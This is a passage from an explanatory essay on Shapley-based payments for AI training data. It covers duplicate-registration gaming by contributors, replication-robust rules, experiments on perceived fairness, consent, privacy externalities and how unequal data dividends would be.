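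The argument against low pay depends on a rule for when sellers leave. In the simulations, a seller who is paid a fraction of the fairshare price stays for the next period with a probability equal to that fraction. A flat low payment therefore makes the sellers with the most valuable data the most likely to leave. If everyone gets $10, a seller with a fairshare price of $20 has a 50% chance of staying, while a seller with a fairshare price of $100 has a 10% chance.

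Zhang and colleagues simulated two buyers and ten sellers over 100 periods, with each seller offering 300 new examples per period. They compared the fairshare price with half that price, a random fraction of it, and a flat 10% of the data's average worth. The cheaper policies were better for the buyers at first, but sellers soon left and the supply of data collapsed. For the buyer with the larger budget, the fairshare price overtook the cheaper policies after 32, 38 or 44 periods, and did so sooner when the buyer gave more weight to the future.

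A short calculation roughly reproduces these numbers. The larger budget was 95% to 100% of what all the data were worth, so the fairshare price left the buyer about 2.5% of that worth in each period. A buyer who always pays a fraction *x* of the price keeps about 1 − *x* of the data's worth and retains a fraction *x* of the sellers. Over time this buyer collects

$$(1-x)(1 + x + x^2 + \dots) = 1$$

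which is one period's worth of data, whatever *x* is. At 2.5% a period, the fair payer needs about 40 periods to catch up. The crossover therefore follows from the assumed budgets and the assumed exit rule, and is not evidence about how real annotators behave.

The exit rule is the weak point because it makes people leave when they receive less than the buyer's maximum, even if the payment is well above their costs. If they stay whenever their costs are covered, the company can pay C just over $90,000 indefinitely. Resentment does drive some people away, but Zhang and colleagues assume its strength rather than measuring it.

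Zhang and colleagues' proof that the fairshare price is best for the buyer too also requires that the buyer still gain something after paying it. A buyer with enough money to pay the data's full worth would gain nothing and have no reason to prefer this price. In their example, the data are worth 2 and the budget is 1.

They also had small language models buy real training examples in mathematics, medicine and physical reasoning. Buyers who used a valuation method generally ended up with better models than those who valued the examples equally or at random. Comparing gradients, as the first-order version of In-Run Data Shapley does, gave the best balance of cost and performance. Its scores correlated at 0.54 with the measured effect of one training step on the mathematics questions and at 0.42 on the physical reasoning questions. The scores are useful for choosing data, but prices based on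 them would be rough for individual examples.

Prices may also be unstable when competing sellers of data set them. Chaudhury, Garg and colleagues prove in *Equilibrium Pricing in Oligopolistic Data Markets* that in some markets, whatever the prices, at least one seller could earn over a third more by changing theirs. This happens because a seller can supply the same data to every buyer.

### Registering the same data twice

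Contributors can also change what they submit. Zhang and colleagues note in their survey of data markets that anyone who holds data can copy them at almost no cost, which is not true of land, labour or capital.

Suppose B registers a copy of its data under another name. The model doesn't improve, so the pool stays at $180,000, but there are now four players. The Shapley values are 6.5 points for A, 6.5 for each of B's two entries and 16.5 for C. B's pay rises from $50,000 to $65,000, and A's falls to $32,500.

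B gains because only the first of the duplicates to join earns anything. With one entry each, A and B are equally likely to be first. With two entries out of three, B is first two times out of three. A can respond in the same way:

| Who registers a copy | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $50,000 | $50,000 | $80,000 |
| B | $32,500 | $65,000 | $82,500 |
| Both A and B | $48,000 | $48,000 | $84,000 |

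Each earns more by copying, whether or not the other copies, but if both copy, both end up with less than if neither had. The money they lose goes to C, who has done nothing. A stranger could also collect $32,500 by downloading A's data from the web and registering them.

Copying data does not always raise a contributor's payment. If C registers a second copy of its own data, C's total value falls from 16 points to 15. No one else has the same data, so C has no rival to take money from. C's data are also worth more when they arrive after A's or B's, and a second copy makes it more likely that one of C's copies comes first.

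C can gain instead by splitting the data into two files that are useless separately, such as patients' test results and the key linking each result to a patient. C's contribution then counts only when the second file arrives, which tends to be later in the order. C's value rises from 16 to 17, so C is paid $5,000 more, and A and B are each paid $2,500 less.

If B's collection is so large that half of it trains the model as well as the whole, B could also submit the two halves separately and earn the same $65,000 as it would with two copies. A check for duplicates would miss this, because no record appears twice. The company could instead value every record separately and add up each owner's total, so that splitting a collection wouldn't change the payment. But reliable values for single records are hard to estimate, and the company would still pay for copies.

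### Rules that don't reward copying

In *A Marketplace for Data*, Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar (2018) give the simplest case of a seller gaining by copying data. Two sellers with identical data each get half of the revenue, but if one registers a copy, that seller gets two thirds. A payment rule is *robust to replication*, in their terms, if copying cannot raise a seller's total pay by more than a set small amount. They argue that a data market needs this property in addition to Shapley's axioms. Their remedy reduces a seller's Shapley value according to how similar the seller's data are to everyone else's. *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019) describes this remedy as a heuristic.

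*Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) gives a more general condition. B's value in the example is a weighted sum of what B's data add to each coalition of the others, with weights that depend on the coalition's size. A rule is robust if copying never raises any of these weights. The Shapley value fails this condition. With one entry, B's weights are 1/3 on the empty coalition, 1/6 on each coalition of one, and 1/3 on the coalition of A and C. With two entries, B's combined weights are 1/2, 1/6 and 1/6. Copying moves weight towards the empty coalition, where B's data add 18 points, and away from the coalition of A and C, where they add nothing.

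The Banzhaf value meets the condition because it gives every coalition equal weight, and that weight halves with each added player. B's combined weight on each coalition is 1/4 whether B has one entry or two. *Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation* also proposes a Robust Shapley value, which reduces some of the Shapley weights. It keeps the symmetry, null-player and additivity axioms but may pay out less than the full gain. Values that put more weight on middle-sized and large coalitions are generally harder to exploit by copying.

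The next table compares five rules before and after B registers a copy. The similarity rule halves an entry's value once for every other entry with the same data. The capped rule lowers the Shapley weight on small coalitions to the weight on middle-sized ones.

| Rule | Points for A, B and C before | After B's copy |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 10, 10, 16 | 6.5, 13, 16.5 |
| Shapley, reduced for similarity | 5, 5, 16 | 1.6, 3.3, 16.5 |
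| Banzhaf | 10.5, 10.5, 16.5 | 5.3, 10.5, 17.3 |
| Shapley, capped | 7, 7, 14 | 3.5, 7, 14.5 |
| Leave-one-out | 0, 0, 18 | 0, 0, 18 |

Only the ordinary Shapley value rewards B for copying, but the robust rules do not protect A. Under the similarity rule, copying cuts B's pay by about a third and A's by about two thirds, so a rival willing to lose some money can seriously hurt A. Under leave-one-out, a stranger who registered a copy of C's data would reduce C's value from 18 to zero.

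Every robust rule that pays identical data equally has this problem. After B copies, A's entry and B's two entries must all receive the same amount, so B's total is twice A's. A robust rule does not let B's total rise, so A must receive at most half of what A received before. The formula ignores who owns the entries, so the same happens if the third entry comes from an honest newcomer who collected the same data independently. Each of the three honest holders would then get at most half of what each of two would have got, while the ordinary Shapley value reduces each from 10 points to 6.5. People whose data resemble other people's, which includes most people in a large group, therefore receive less because the rule guards against cheats.

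These rules also stop deterring copying if the company scales the values to fill a fixed pool. Scaled Banzhaf values pay B $50,400 before copying and about $57,300 afterwards, because the copy lowers the total and scaling raises everyone's points to make up for it. The capped rule has the same weakness, so to keep it robust, the company must pay a fixed $5,000 per point and leave $40,000 of the $180,000 undistributed. If the company keeps this money, it profits from every pair of similar contributors, so the money would be better placed in a common fund.

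A market's design can prevent part of the problem before any calculation. The market described in *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets* gives participants no access to each other's data, so they cannot resell what they bought there. But B can still register its own data twice.

The valuer could also treat all the near-duplicates as one player. A and B then get 21 points between them, the same as with a data union, however many copies anyone registers. But if the company splits those points by entry instead of by person, B gets 14 and A gets 7, so the company still has to check who is behind each entry.

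## Whether people judge Shapley shares fair

Contributors may also turn down a payment because they think it is unfair. Zhang and colleagues assumed the strength of this reaction in their simulated market. It is easy to confuse the claim that real people find the axioms fair with the claim that they call the resulting division fair when they see it.

People who accept the axioms may not realize what they imply until they see the payments. Suppose one person has a right glove and two others each have a left glove. A pair sells for $12, and a single glove is worth nothing. The Shapley value gives the owner of the right glove $8 and the other two $2 each. Nizri, Azaria and Hazon point out in *Improving the Perception of Fairness in Shapley-Based Allocations* that this may seem unfair because the right glove is also worthless alone, but that any other division breaks an axiom. Someone who finds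 $8 too much must therefore either accept the division or reject an axiom.

### Dividing money between strangers

De Clippel and Rozen (2019), in *Fairness through the Lens of Cooperative Game Theory*, asked people at a Brown University laboratory to divide money among three others. Each of these observers learned what the three recipients could earn together and in pairs. No recipient could earn anything alone. The observer then divided the full amount and earned the same fee however it was divided.

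The experiment had three versions. In the first, recipients answered trivia questions to collect objects, such as a left shoe that was worth money only with someone else's right shoe. In the second, they received the same objects at random. The third was about three imaginary musicians who could perform as a duo or a trio.

In one game the trio would earn $900, and the three possible duos $800, $600 and $400. An equal split gives each musician $300, and the Shapley values are $400, $300 and $200. On average the observers chose $374, $296 and $231, which lies between the two. The same pattern appeared in the other games, and a rule with a single parameter described it well:

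$$\text{payment}_i = \delta \times \text{Shapley value}_i + (1-\delta) \times \text{equal share}$$

A weight *δ* of 0 gives the equal split, and a weight of 1 gives the Shapley value.

| | Quiz | Random objects | Musicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observers in the analysis | 84 | 105 | 85 |
| Estimated weight on the Shapley value | 0.368 | 0.369 | 0.613 |
| Observers who split equally whenever the total was divisible by three | 28 | 42 | 15 |
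| Observers whose choices were closest to the pure Shapley value | 5% | 11% | 20% |
| Observers who gave nothing to a recipient who added nothing | 35% | 30% | 27% |

The analysis leaves out 12 people who split the money unequally even when all three recipients were interchangeable.

Three of the axioms support the mixed rule. De Clippel and Rozen prove that in games like theirs, the only rules that hand out all the money, treat interchangeable recipients alike and respect additivity are mixtures of the equal split and the Shapley value. The experiment required observers to hand out all the money, and on average they treated interchangeable recipients alike and mostly respected additivity. They broke the null-player axiom. In the two versions with real recipients, someone who added nothing to any group still received $11 to $13 out of $60 on average.

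The weight of 0.37 is an average over people who disagreed. In the two versions with real recipients, a third or more of the observers leaned strongly towards equal shares. Without these observers, the weight rises to 0.52 in the quiz version and 0.60 in the version with random objects.

It made almost no difference whether the recipients had earned their objects or received them by luck, but observers never saw the quiz questions or how well anyone had answered. The higher weight for the musicians is harder to interpret. A familiar story may have helped people see who mattered to the group, or people may find it easier to give a small share to an imaginary person than to someone in the same room. Students of economics and related subjects put about 0.2 more weight on the Shapley value than others did. If that difference is real, the people who design payment schemes may overestimate how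 natural the rule seems to everyone else.

### When people can earn something alone

Data contributors are usually worth something alone, as A is with 18 points. D'Eon and Larson (2020) studied this case in *Testing Axioms Against Human Reward Divisions in Cooperative Games* by letting the recipients have earnings of their own. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, divided 60 gold pieces among Alice, Bob and Charlie, three characters who play a video game together. After removing careless answers, D'Eon and Larson kept 75 people in one experiment and 74 in another.

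Several games had the same Shapley values for different reasons. In one game with Shapley values of 30, 15 and 15, the strongest player could earn 40 alone, the others could earn 10 each, and every pair could earn 60. Of the 75 workers, 14 gave the players roughly what each could earn alone: 40, 10 and 10. In another game with the same Shapley values, half of the difference between the players came from what the pairs could earn, and only 3 workers chose that division. At least 25 workers split the gold equally in every game.

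D'Eon and Larson then checked the workers' choices against several principles:

| Principle | How often the workers followed it |
|---|---|
| Symmetry | 87% of divisions |
| Null player | 11% of divisions gave the useless player nothing |
| Additivity | 58% of comparisons |
| A player who never adds less than another gets at least as much | 89% of divisions in one experiment, 96% in the other |

The additivity test compared games that differed only in what each player earned alone, which changed by the same amount for all three players. The total stayed at 60, so additivity and symmetry together require the same division in each game. Most of the comparisons that passed came from workers who always split the total equally and so would have passed any test of this kind.

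Neither experiment tested the efficiency axiom, because participants had to divide all the money. A company that keeps 82% of its revenue departs from that axiom more visibly than from any other, and these results do not show how fair people would find that.

The mixture of equal and Shapley shares also failed to describe the averages in most of the second experiment's games, and in four of them nobody chose the Shapley value. *The Effects of Single-Player Coalitions on Reward Divisions in Cooperative Games*, an earlier version of the work by d'Eon, Larson and Law, describes the averages better. It splits a Shapley value into an equal share, an adjustment for what people earn alone, and an adjustment for what pairs earn. C's 16 points are an equal share of 12, minus 2 because C earns the least alone, plus 6 because C is so useful in a pair. A's 10 points are 12 plus 1 minus 3.

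The workers' average divisions roughly fitted a rule that counts 65% of the adjustment for solo earnings and 25% of the adjustment for pairs. For C this gives 12 − 1.3 + 1.5 = 12.2 points, and for A and B 11.9 points each. C's weakness alone and strength in pairs almost cancel out, so the rule comes close to an equal split. The rule's predictions differed from the averages by up to 4 gold pieces out of 60, and it described few individual workers apart from those who always split equally.

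### What these rules would pay A, B and C

Applied to the $180,000 pool, the rules give the following payments:

| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | $60,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Solo and pair weights from the video-game experiments | $59,500 | $59,500 | $61,000 |
| Mixed, with the quiz weight of 0.368 | $56,320 | $56,320 | $67,360 |
| Mixed, half equal and half Shapley | $55,000 | $55,000 | $70,000 |
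| Mixed, with the musicians' weight of 0.613 | $53,870 | $53,870 | $72,260 |
| Shapley | $50,000 | $50,000 | $80,000 |

Sharing costs C $90,000. If the company adopted the half-and-half rule because outsiders find it fairer, the gap between that cost and C's payment would grow from $10,000 to $20,000.

The equal part also attracts people with worthless data. In a laboratory the three recipients are fixed, so an observer who gives the useless one $10 is being kind to one person, but anyone can register for a data payment. Under the half-and-half rule, a stranger with worthless data would collect $22,500, and A, B and C would each lose $7,500. If strangers registered 97 worthless files, they would collect $87,300, nearly half of the pool. B would also gain more by registering a second copy, $22,500 compared with $15,000 under the pure Shapley rule.

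A data market therefore needs the protection of the null-player axiom in a way that a group of three musicians does not. A company that wants to include an equal share in its payments could pay that share once to each verified person whose records pass a basic quality check. This would keep the generosity that observers showed, but the company would have to know who the contributors are.

### Explaining a division

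Judging a proposed division is easier than choosing one. Nizri and colleagues showed people the Shapley division of a game and asked how much they agreed that it was fair, on a scale from 1 to 7 with 4 as neutral. In the main experiment, 630 people on Mechanical Turk each rated the divisions of two games.

Some of them saw an explanation that broke the game into simpler sub-games. In each sub-game, some players contribute nothing and the rest contribute equally, so the division looks obvious. The sub-games add up to the original game and, by additivity, so do the payments. For A, B and C the breakdown in points of accuracy is:

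| Sub-game | Worth | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| B alone | 18 | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| C alone | 12 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| A and B together | −18 | −9 | −9 | 0 |
| A and C together | 6 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| B and C together | 6 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| All three together | −6 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| **Total** | **36** | **10** | **10** | **16** |

The fourth row corrects for the overlap between A and B. Each receives 18 points for data that are worth 18 points only once, so each gives back half.

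People who saw such a breakdown gave an average rating of 5.32, and it beat the other kinds of explanation in all six games. *Explainable Shapley-Based Allocation (Student Abstract)*, a shorter report on 210 participants by Nizri, Hazon and Azaria (2022), gives averages of 5.3 with the breakdown and 4.4 with a general statement of the Shapley value's merits, on a seven-point scale. The general statement therefore left people only slightly above neutral. In a separate test, 120 people rated divisions of the money in two very simple games. The Shapley division scored about 5.8, while one that gave all the money to the players who had contributed nothing scored between 2.1 and 2.5. The breakdown thus raised ratings about two thirds of the way from the general statement's average to the Shapley division's score in the simple games.

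Going by these figures, most people call Shapley shares fair when the game is simple enough for them to see the axioms, but they are lukewarm about the same rule in a complicated game until someone explains it to them.

There is some evidence that the higher rating shows agreement rather than persuasion. People rated the perverse division low, so they did not approve of everything on the screen. The breakdown also did about as well without its written commentary, which suggests that the arithmetic mattered more than the wording. Changing one's mind after checking an argument step by step is a reasonable way to come to agree with it.

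However, the commentary told participants what "the fair division" of each sub-game was, and nobody in the main experiment saw a rival division explained as carefully. The mixed rule is also additive, so the same sub-games could explain it, with a small payment to the players who add nothing. If people rated that division just as highly, the explanation would account for the ratings. Participants in the other two experiments mostly gave something to players who add nothing when they could choose, although those players get nothing in any sub-game of the breakdown. The ratings show that people can come to accept a Shapley division, but not that they would choose it.

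The breakdown may also work less well for data. Ratings were lower for three of the six games, and Nizri and colleagues suggest that negative sub-games confused people in those games. This explanation is doubtful, because their own method also gives one of the better-rated games a negative sub-game. If it is correct, though, data payments would be hard to explain, since overlapping data always produce negative sub-games. The number of sub-games is also a problem, because it can grow as fast as the number of coalitions.

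### A test with real bonuses

In *Paying Crowd Workers for Collaborative Work*, D'Eon, Goh and colleagues (2019) studied a case closer to paying people for data. They had 130 workers type out short podcast clips as they listened, without pausing. Each worker was grouped with two earlier participants, and the group earned 5 cents for every 10 words that at least one member had typed correctly. After each clip, the workers saw all three transcripts and the bonuses, and rated the division as fair, neutral or unfair.

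Different workers saw different rules. One rule paid everyone equally, and another paid in proportion to the number of correct words. A third paid the Shapley value, which in effect divides the money for each word among the people who typed it. A fourth, deliberately unfair rule gave half the bonus to the worst typist.

Workers rated the proportional and Shapley bonuses as fairer than equal ones, and their ratings of equal bonuses did not differ significantly from those of the deliberately unfair rule. People here could see that they had done different amounts of work, which may explain the apparent conflict with the many equal splits in the other experiments.

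The ratings also depended on who gained. The better a worker had performed relative to the group, the less fair they found equal pay and the fairer they found Shapley pay. Only ratings of the proportional rule did not vary with performance. A company that surveys its own contributors should therefore expect the owners of the most valuable data to like the Shapley value best.

D'Eon and colleagues then showed the bonuses to 63 people who had not taken part. These outsiders ranked the proportional rule first, the Shapley value second and equal pay third. They may have preferred the proportional rule because they could check it easily, whereas checking a Shapley bonus requires knowing which words overlapped.

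Under proportional pay, C would go from the best-paid contributor to the worst-paid. The number of words a worker types correctly is what that worker would have earned the group alone, so the equivalent for data is the utility of each contributor's data alone. This is 18, 18 and 12 points for A, B and C, so they would receive $67,500, $67,500 and $45,000. C falls because the rule ignores both the overlap between A and B and C's value in combination with either of them. The rule would also pay in full for every copy of the same data.

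The median bonus was only 96.5 cents. In a final survey, workers' overall ratings of the equal, proportional and Shapley bonuses did not differ significantly. Their improvement at the task didn't either. Fairer bonuses may matter more to people who depend on the money, but this experiment can't confirm that.

### Effort, need and equality

All of these rules except the equal split reward contribution in some form. Someone might instead think that pay should follow effort. If the costs of sharing from the earlier example ($20,000, $30,000 and $90,000) stand in for effort, dividing the pool in proportion to them would pay A about $25,700, B $38,600 and C $115,700. C's share therefore ranges from $45,000 to almost $116,000, depending on which rule a person considers fair.

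Paying by effort also breaks symmetry, since B would earn 50% more than A for nearly the same data. Participants in the experiments respected symmetry, but they didn't know who had worked harder. D'Eon and colleagues point out that even the theory behind proportional pay doesn't specify whether the input is time, quantity or quality. Rewarding effort in a data market would also pay people for collecting data inefficiently. It seems better to cover reasonable costs separately, as the participation condition requires, than to build effort into the shares.

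It is harder to tell how need affects people's views of fairness, because none of the experiments told participants that one recipient was poorer or sicker than another. A group of patients might well want more of the money to go to its worst-off members. The group would have to decide this itself, since a utility function contains no information about need. D'Eon and colleagues suggest that the equal part of the mixed rule could guarantee a minimum wage to people whose measured contribution is small.

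The equal split, like the Shapley value, can be derived from axioms. Dimitrov and Sun (2025), in *Blend-in fairness and equal split*, start from the idea that people in some cultures value fitting in with a group more than standing out from it. Their principle requires a person's pay to stay the same if the only changes are that the other members swap roles and the amount the person could earn alone rises or falls. They prove that the equal split is the only rule that satisfies this principle together with additivity and weak versions of the other axioms. However, the workers who divided gold pieces according to solo earnings would reject this principle.

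Attitudes may also vary between countries. Dimitrov and Sun cite research showing that Americans and Scandinavians differ over which inequalities are fair. De Clippel and Rozen's observers were mostly students at one American university or its neighbour, and all of d'Eon and Larson's workers lived in the United States. A company that trains on data from around the world should not assume that these participants' answers hold everywhere.

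### How far laboratory games resemble data

*The Fairness Fair* (2023), which calls for more research on perceived fairness, names only three recent efforts to test such axioms on people, by de Clippel and Rozen, d'Eon and Larson, and Nizri and colleagues. None involved data. The transcription experiment is the closest substitute, but its participants were paid for new work, not for records or pictures they already had.

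The laboratory games differ from data payments in several important ways. Participants received a short table of what each group could earn and had no reason to doubt it, while a company's table depends on choices that can change the shares a great deal. The games had three recipients, while a data payment may have thousands. No outsider kept most of the money, so participants had no chance to object to the size of the pool. The recipients had agreed to take part or were imaginary, so permission was not an issue.

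A company could test this more directly, at little expense, by explaining several payment rules equally well to its contributors and letting them choose one before anyone computes a value. The contributors would not yet know which rule favoured them, so their choices would be less self-interested than the transcribers' ratings.

### Consent, credit and the right to refuse

For many artists, the division of the money is not the main issue. *When Algorithms Meet Artists* (Mukherjee-Gandhi and Muellerklein, 2025) analysed a survey of 252 working artists in the United States, which covered whether AI is a threat, whether it is useful, who owns its output, what companies should disclose and how they should pay. The artists gave 137 different combinations of answers.

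The most common combination of views was shared by 18 artists. They saw AI as both a threat to jobs and a useful development, wanted companies to disclose what they train on, and thought that ownership belonged to the artist, yet they would donate their own work as training data for free. Another 14 artists, who were neutral about AI, wanted disclosure and a share of revenue but made no claim to own the output. These answers suggest that wanting control and wanting money are separate demands, though the groups are too small to show how many artists overall prefer each kind of payment.

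Some of the artists objected to the business itself. One wrote that companies "have no right to profit from" the technology because it was trained on copyrighted material. Another proposed a tax on companies and individuals who use AI art trained on other people's work. A third was unsure but thought using someone's work should involve "a financial contribution". A Shapley share would be a reasonable answer to the third artist. It would not satisfy the first, and the tax proposed by the second would raise money without measuring anyone's contribution.

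The formula does not account for permission. It gives C's data 16 points whether C volunteered them, sold them or found out later that the company had copied them. Mukherjee-Gandhi and Muellerklein cite a scholarly argument that training commercial models on artists' work without permission is a form of labour theft. On that view, paying the artist afterwards is closer to compensation for a wrong than to a wage, and the model's gain in accuracy is a poor measure of what the company owes.

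Consent therefore has to be settled before the shares are calculated, when the company decides whose data to include. Suppose C lets researchers use the data but forbids commercial use. Raising C's payment does not meet that condition. The company has to train its commercial product without C's data, and A and B are paid less, as they were when C stayed out because of cost. They may think this unfair, but neither of them has a claim on C's data. If the company uses C's data anyway and pays C $80,000, the payment satisfies the axioms, but the company still wrongs C.

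Credit is also separate from payment, and a company can name the artists whose work it used with or without paying them. An artist who would give work away may still care about being named, and for that artist a correct list of sources matters more than a precise score. Naming artists doesn't have to use money from the payment pool, but the company does have to know whose work it used.

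## Social costs and benefits the value leaves out

Everyone in the fairness experiments divided money among the people who helped earn it. A model also affects people who supplied no data and bought nothing, and a cost or benefit to people outside a transaction is called an *externality*. The *social value* of a data set is the sum of its effects on everyone, including these outsiders.

When the utility is one model's accuracy, the Shapley value omits:

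- the loss of privacy for the people in the records, which is also among contributors' own costs
- facts that the records reveal about people who are not in them
- the data's use in other models, where they may help much more or much less
- public benefits, such as earlier diagnoses for patients elsewhere
- harm that people do with the model, such as fraud
- lost income for people whose work the model replaces

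Private and social gains can differ widely. Asriyan and Kohlhas (2026) fitted an economic model to data on American firms and estimated that advances in data processing raised productivity by 3.8% to 4.4% over two decades but welfare by only 0.3% to 1.4%, partly because firms produced too much information. Using data in other models can also have both benefits and costs. *Equilibrium of Data Markets with Externality* (2023) studies markets in which one buyer's purchase usually makes the same data less valuable to its rivals.

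### What one person's data reveal about another

Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022), in *Too Much Data*, argue that markets make personal data too cheap because each person's data also describe other people. Their model can be applied to a company that wants to predict the health of two sisters, Ines and Maya.

Complete knowledge of one sister is worth $100 to the company, but being completely known would cost her $200. The company should therefore buy neither record. Each record is an imperfect measurement that removes half of the company's uncertainty about its owner. The sisters' health has a correlation of 0.9, so each record also removes 40.5% of the uncertainty about the other sister. The lowest price a person will accept is

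$$p = v\,\frac{(1-\ell)^2}{2-\ell}$$

where *v* is what being completely known would cost her, and $\ell$ is the share of the uncertainty about her that other people's data have already removed. If nobody else has sold, $\ell$ is zero and each sister asks for $100, which is more than her record is worth to the company. The outcome changes if each expects the other to sell:

1. Ines's record alone costs Maya $81 in privacy, whatever Maya does.
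2. Maya's own record would reveal a further 22.2% about her, which costs her another $44. She therefore accepts $44.
3. Ines reasons in the same way and also accepts $44.
4. The company pays $89 for information worth $125 to it. Each sister loses $125 in privacy and receives $44, which leaves her $81 worse off.

The company gains $37 and the sisters together lose $162. When the correlation is above about 0.85, as it is here, the company pays less for both records than it would for one. An observer who saw the sisters sell for $44 might conclude that they care little about privacy, as some economists have concluded about people who willingly give data away.

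Refusing together would protect the sisters. If neither sells, neither wants to be the first to accept $44, because a lone seller loses $100 in privacy. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that when several outcomes are stable, the one best for the company occurs. With these numbers, the company could not profitably break a joint refusal, because it would have to offer one sister $100 and the other $44, a total of $144 for information worth $125. A data union could therefore help its members by letting them refuse together, even if it never negotiated a higher price.

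Refusing to sell protects a person much less if others still sell. Suppose Ines would lose only $50 from being completely known, while Maya would lose $1,000. The company buys Ines's record for $25, and Maya loses $405 even though she sells nothing. Chen and Ke (2025), in *Data Externalities and Data Acquisition by Online Platforms*, make the same point about privacy laws that rely on consent, since other people's data can reveal the preferences of someone who opts out.

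Acemoglu and colleagues prove that the market works well if some people value their privacy more than the company values their data, but their data are uncorrelated with everyone else's. Otherwise it usually fails, and can fail severely. In one example, ten people value their privacy at slightly less than the company would pay for their data, and ten others value it at more. Even a weak correlation between the two groups' data can make the market worse than no market. Competition between platforms doesn't solve the problem and may make it worse.

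Shapley payments also tend to give a high value to records that reveal a lot about strangers, even though some of those strangers would have paid to remain hard to predict. This happens because accuracy on a validation set measures how well the training records predict other people.

The argument is weaker when people benefit from the prediction. Acemoglu and colleagues treat all knowledge of a person as harmful to that person, but a patient may gain from an accurate diagnosis. *The Economics of Social Data* (2020) describes a case in which other people's data help a consumer. If everyone's records contain the same error, comparing them lets each consumer correct for it, even though the others' records alone reveal nothing about that consumer. Many economists have argued that markets produce too little data sharing, because data improve products. Both views can be right for different uses,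 and too much sharing seems more likely where companies use predictions to set individual prices than where doctors use them to treat patients.

A tax tailored to each person's data transactions would correct the prices, but Acemoglu and colleagues consider it impractical because the tax authority would have to know how much each person values privacy and what each record reveals about others. They show that a uniform tax can help under some conditions. They also propose an intermediary that removes from each record whatever it reveals about other people before the company sees it. This could work for a service that only personalises itself to the person selling the data, but it suits model training poorly because a model learns to predict new people from the information the intermediary removes.

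### When payment changes prices

Payments for data can also change what companies charge. Luo, Manzoor and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement*, analyse a platform, such as a stock-photo site, that sells two creators' pictures alongside pictures from an AI model trained on their work. They assume that:

- Customers' tastes lie evenly along a line with one creator at each end. Customers like a creator's pictures less the further their taste is from that creator's style, but the AI matches every taste exactly.
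- The AI's quality depends on the quality of both creators' pictures. Without their data, it earns nothing.
- The platform sets one price for both creators' pictures and another for AI pictures.
- Creators receive a share of the sales of their own pictures. If the platform also pays for training data, they split the same percentage of AI revenue equally and may opt out of training.
- A creator whose income doesn't cover the cost of taking part leaves the platform and withdraws her data.

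With their illustrative settings, in which the creators' share is 30%, a market of 1,000 customers gives these results when one unit of money in the model stands for $100:

| | Before AI | AI, no payment for training data | AI, with payment for training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a creator's picture | $27.50 | $35.10 | $62.50 |
| Price of an AI picture | – | $55 | $55 |
| Customers of the weaker creator | 125 | 49 | 0 |
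| Customers of the stronger creator | 425 | 349 | 75 |
| Customers of the AI | – | 602 | 925 |
| Weaker creator's income | $1,031 | $516 | $7,631 |
| Stronger creator's income | $3,506 | $3,675 | $9,038 |
| Platform's profit | $10,588 | $42,892 | $38,894 |
| Customers' benefit beyond what they pay | $9,813 | $6,209 | $281 |

Without payment for training data, the weaker creator stays only if her sales cover her costs. The platform needs her data, so it keeps the price of creators' pictures low enough for 49 customers to choose hers. With payment, her share of AI revenue covers her costs, so the platform no longer needs to protect her sales. It raises the price of creators' pictures above the price of AI pictures, and she loses all her customers, even though the AI's quality and price are the same in both cases.

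Both creators earn more, and the total gain to everyone rises by about 5% because more customers get a picture that fits their taste. But customers lose nearly all their benefit. As the AI improves, the platform that pays for data keeps raising the price of creators' pictures until nobody buys them, while the platform that doesn't pay leaves that price unchanged. A policy meant to protect creators' incomes could therefore succeed while stopping the public from buying their pictures.

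Paying by contribution doesn't prevent this. If the utility measures the AI's quality, the creators' shares are in the ratio 7:4, since their contributions to quality add up. If it measures the AI's revenue, their shares are equal, because at these prices the AI sells nothing unless both contribute. The weaker creator would receive about $5,550 under the first rule and $7,631 under the second, and would have no customers under either. But if her pictures taught the AI very little, the quality-based payment might not cover her costs, while an equal split still would.

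Several changes would weaken the result. If the platform kept permanent rights to the data of creators who leave, it would have less reason to protect creators' sales when it isn't paying for their data. If customers had to work hard to get the picture they want from the AI, the weaker creator would regain some sales, which in the example happens once the effort costs each customer more than about $36. A platform with thousands of similar photographers could also lose one with little effect, so the weaker creator would no longer have the bargaining power that protects them here.

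The model does not cover a chatbot company that trains on illustrators' work but doesn't set their prices. It also treats the creators' output as fixed, so it can't predict whether they would keep making new pictures. Luo and colleagues describe a possible mechanism but give no evidence of how often it occurs.

### Who would receive the money

Even a scheme that harms no outsiders may send the money to people who need it least. Vincent, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Mapping the Potential and Pitfalls of "Data Dividends"*, simulated payments for ten prediction tasks, including credit, heart disease and product reviews. They estimated each record's leave-one-out value and turned the values into payments in four ways. They measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone receives the same and 100 when one person receives everything. For comparison, incomes in the United States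 had a Gini index of 39.1, and those in Finland 25.9.

They also compared the median payments of groups defined by sex, age or race in three of the data sets. A ratio of 1 means that the medians were equal:

| How values become payments | Average ratio of the lower median to the higher |
|---|---|
| Add the same amount to every value, so that the lowest is zero | 1.0 |
| Pay everyone above the median twice as much as everyone below | 0.70 |
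| Drop the minus signs | 0.56 |
| Set negative values to zero | 0.24 |

Adding a constant produced nearly equal payments in the tasks where each person supplied one record, probably because offsetting a few very harmful records takes a large constant, which makes the differences between everyone else relatively small. Dropping the minus signs or setting negative values to zero raised some Gini indexes to around 80. In a simulation of incomes with an average payment of $1, a small group received $25 to $50 each. When Vincent and colleagues dropped the minus signs, the median man in that data set received 2.5 times as much as the median woman.

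In the two review data sets, a few people wrote most of the reviews, so payments based on value were about as unequal as flat fees per review. Adding up each person's values before converting them to money almost eliminated the inequality, with a Gini index of at most 1.6.

These figures describe inequality in the payments, not the payments' effect on incomes. An unequal dividend could narrow the income gap if poorer people received most of it. The values were also estimates, and their correlation with the results of actual retraining was 0.93 for logistic regression but only 0.24 for neural networks.

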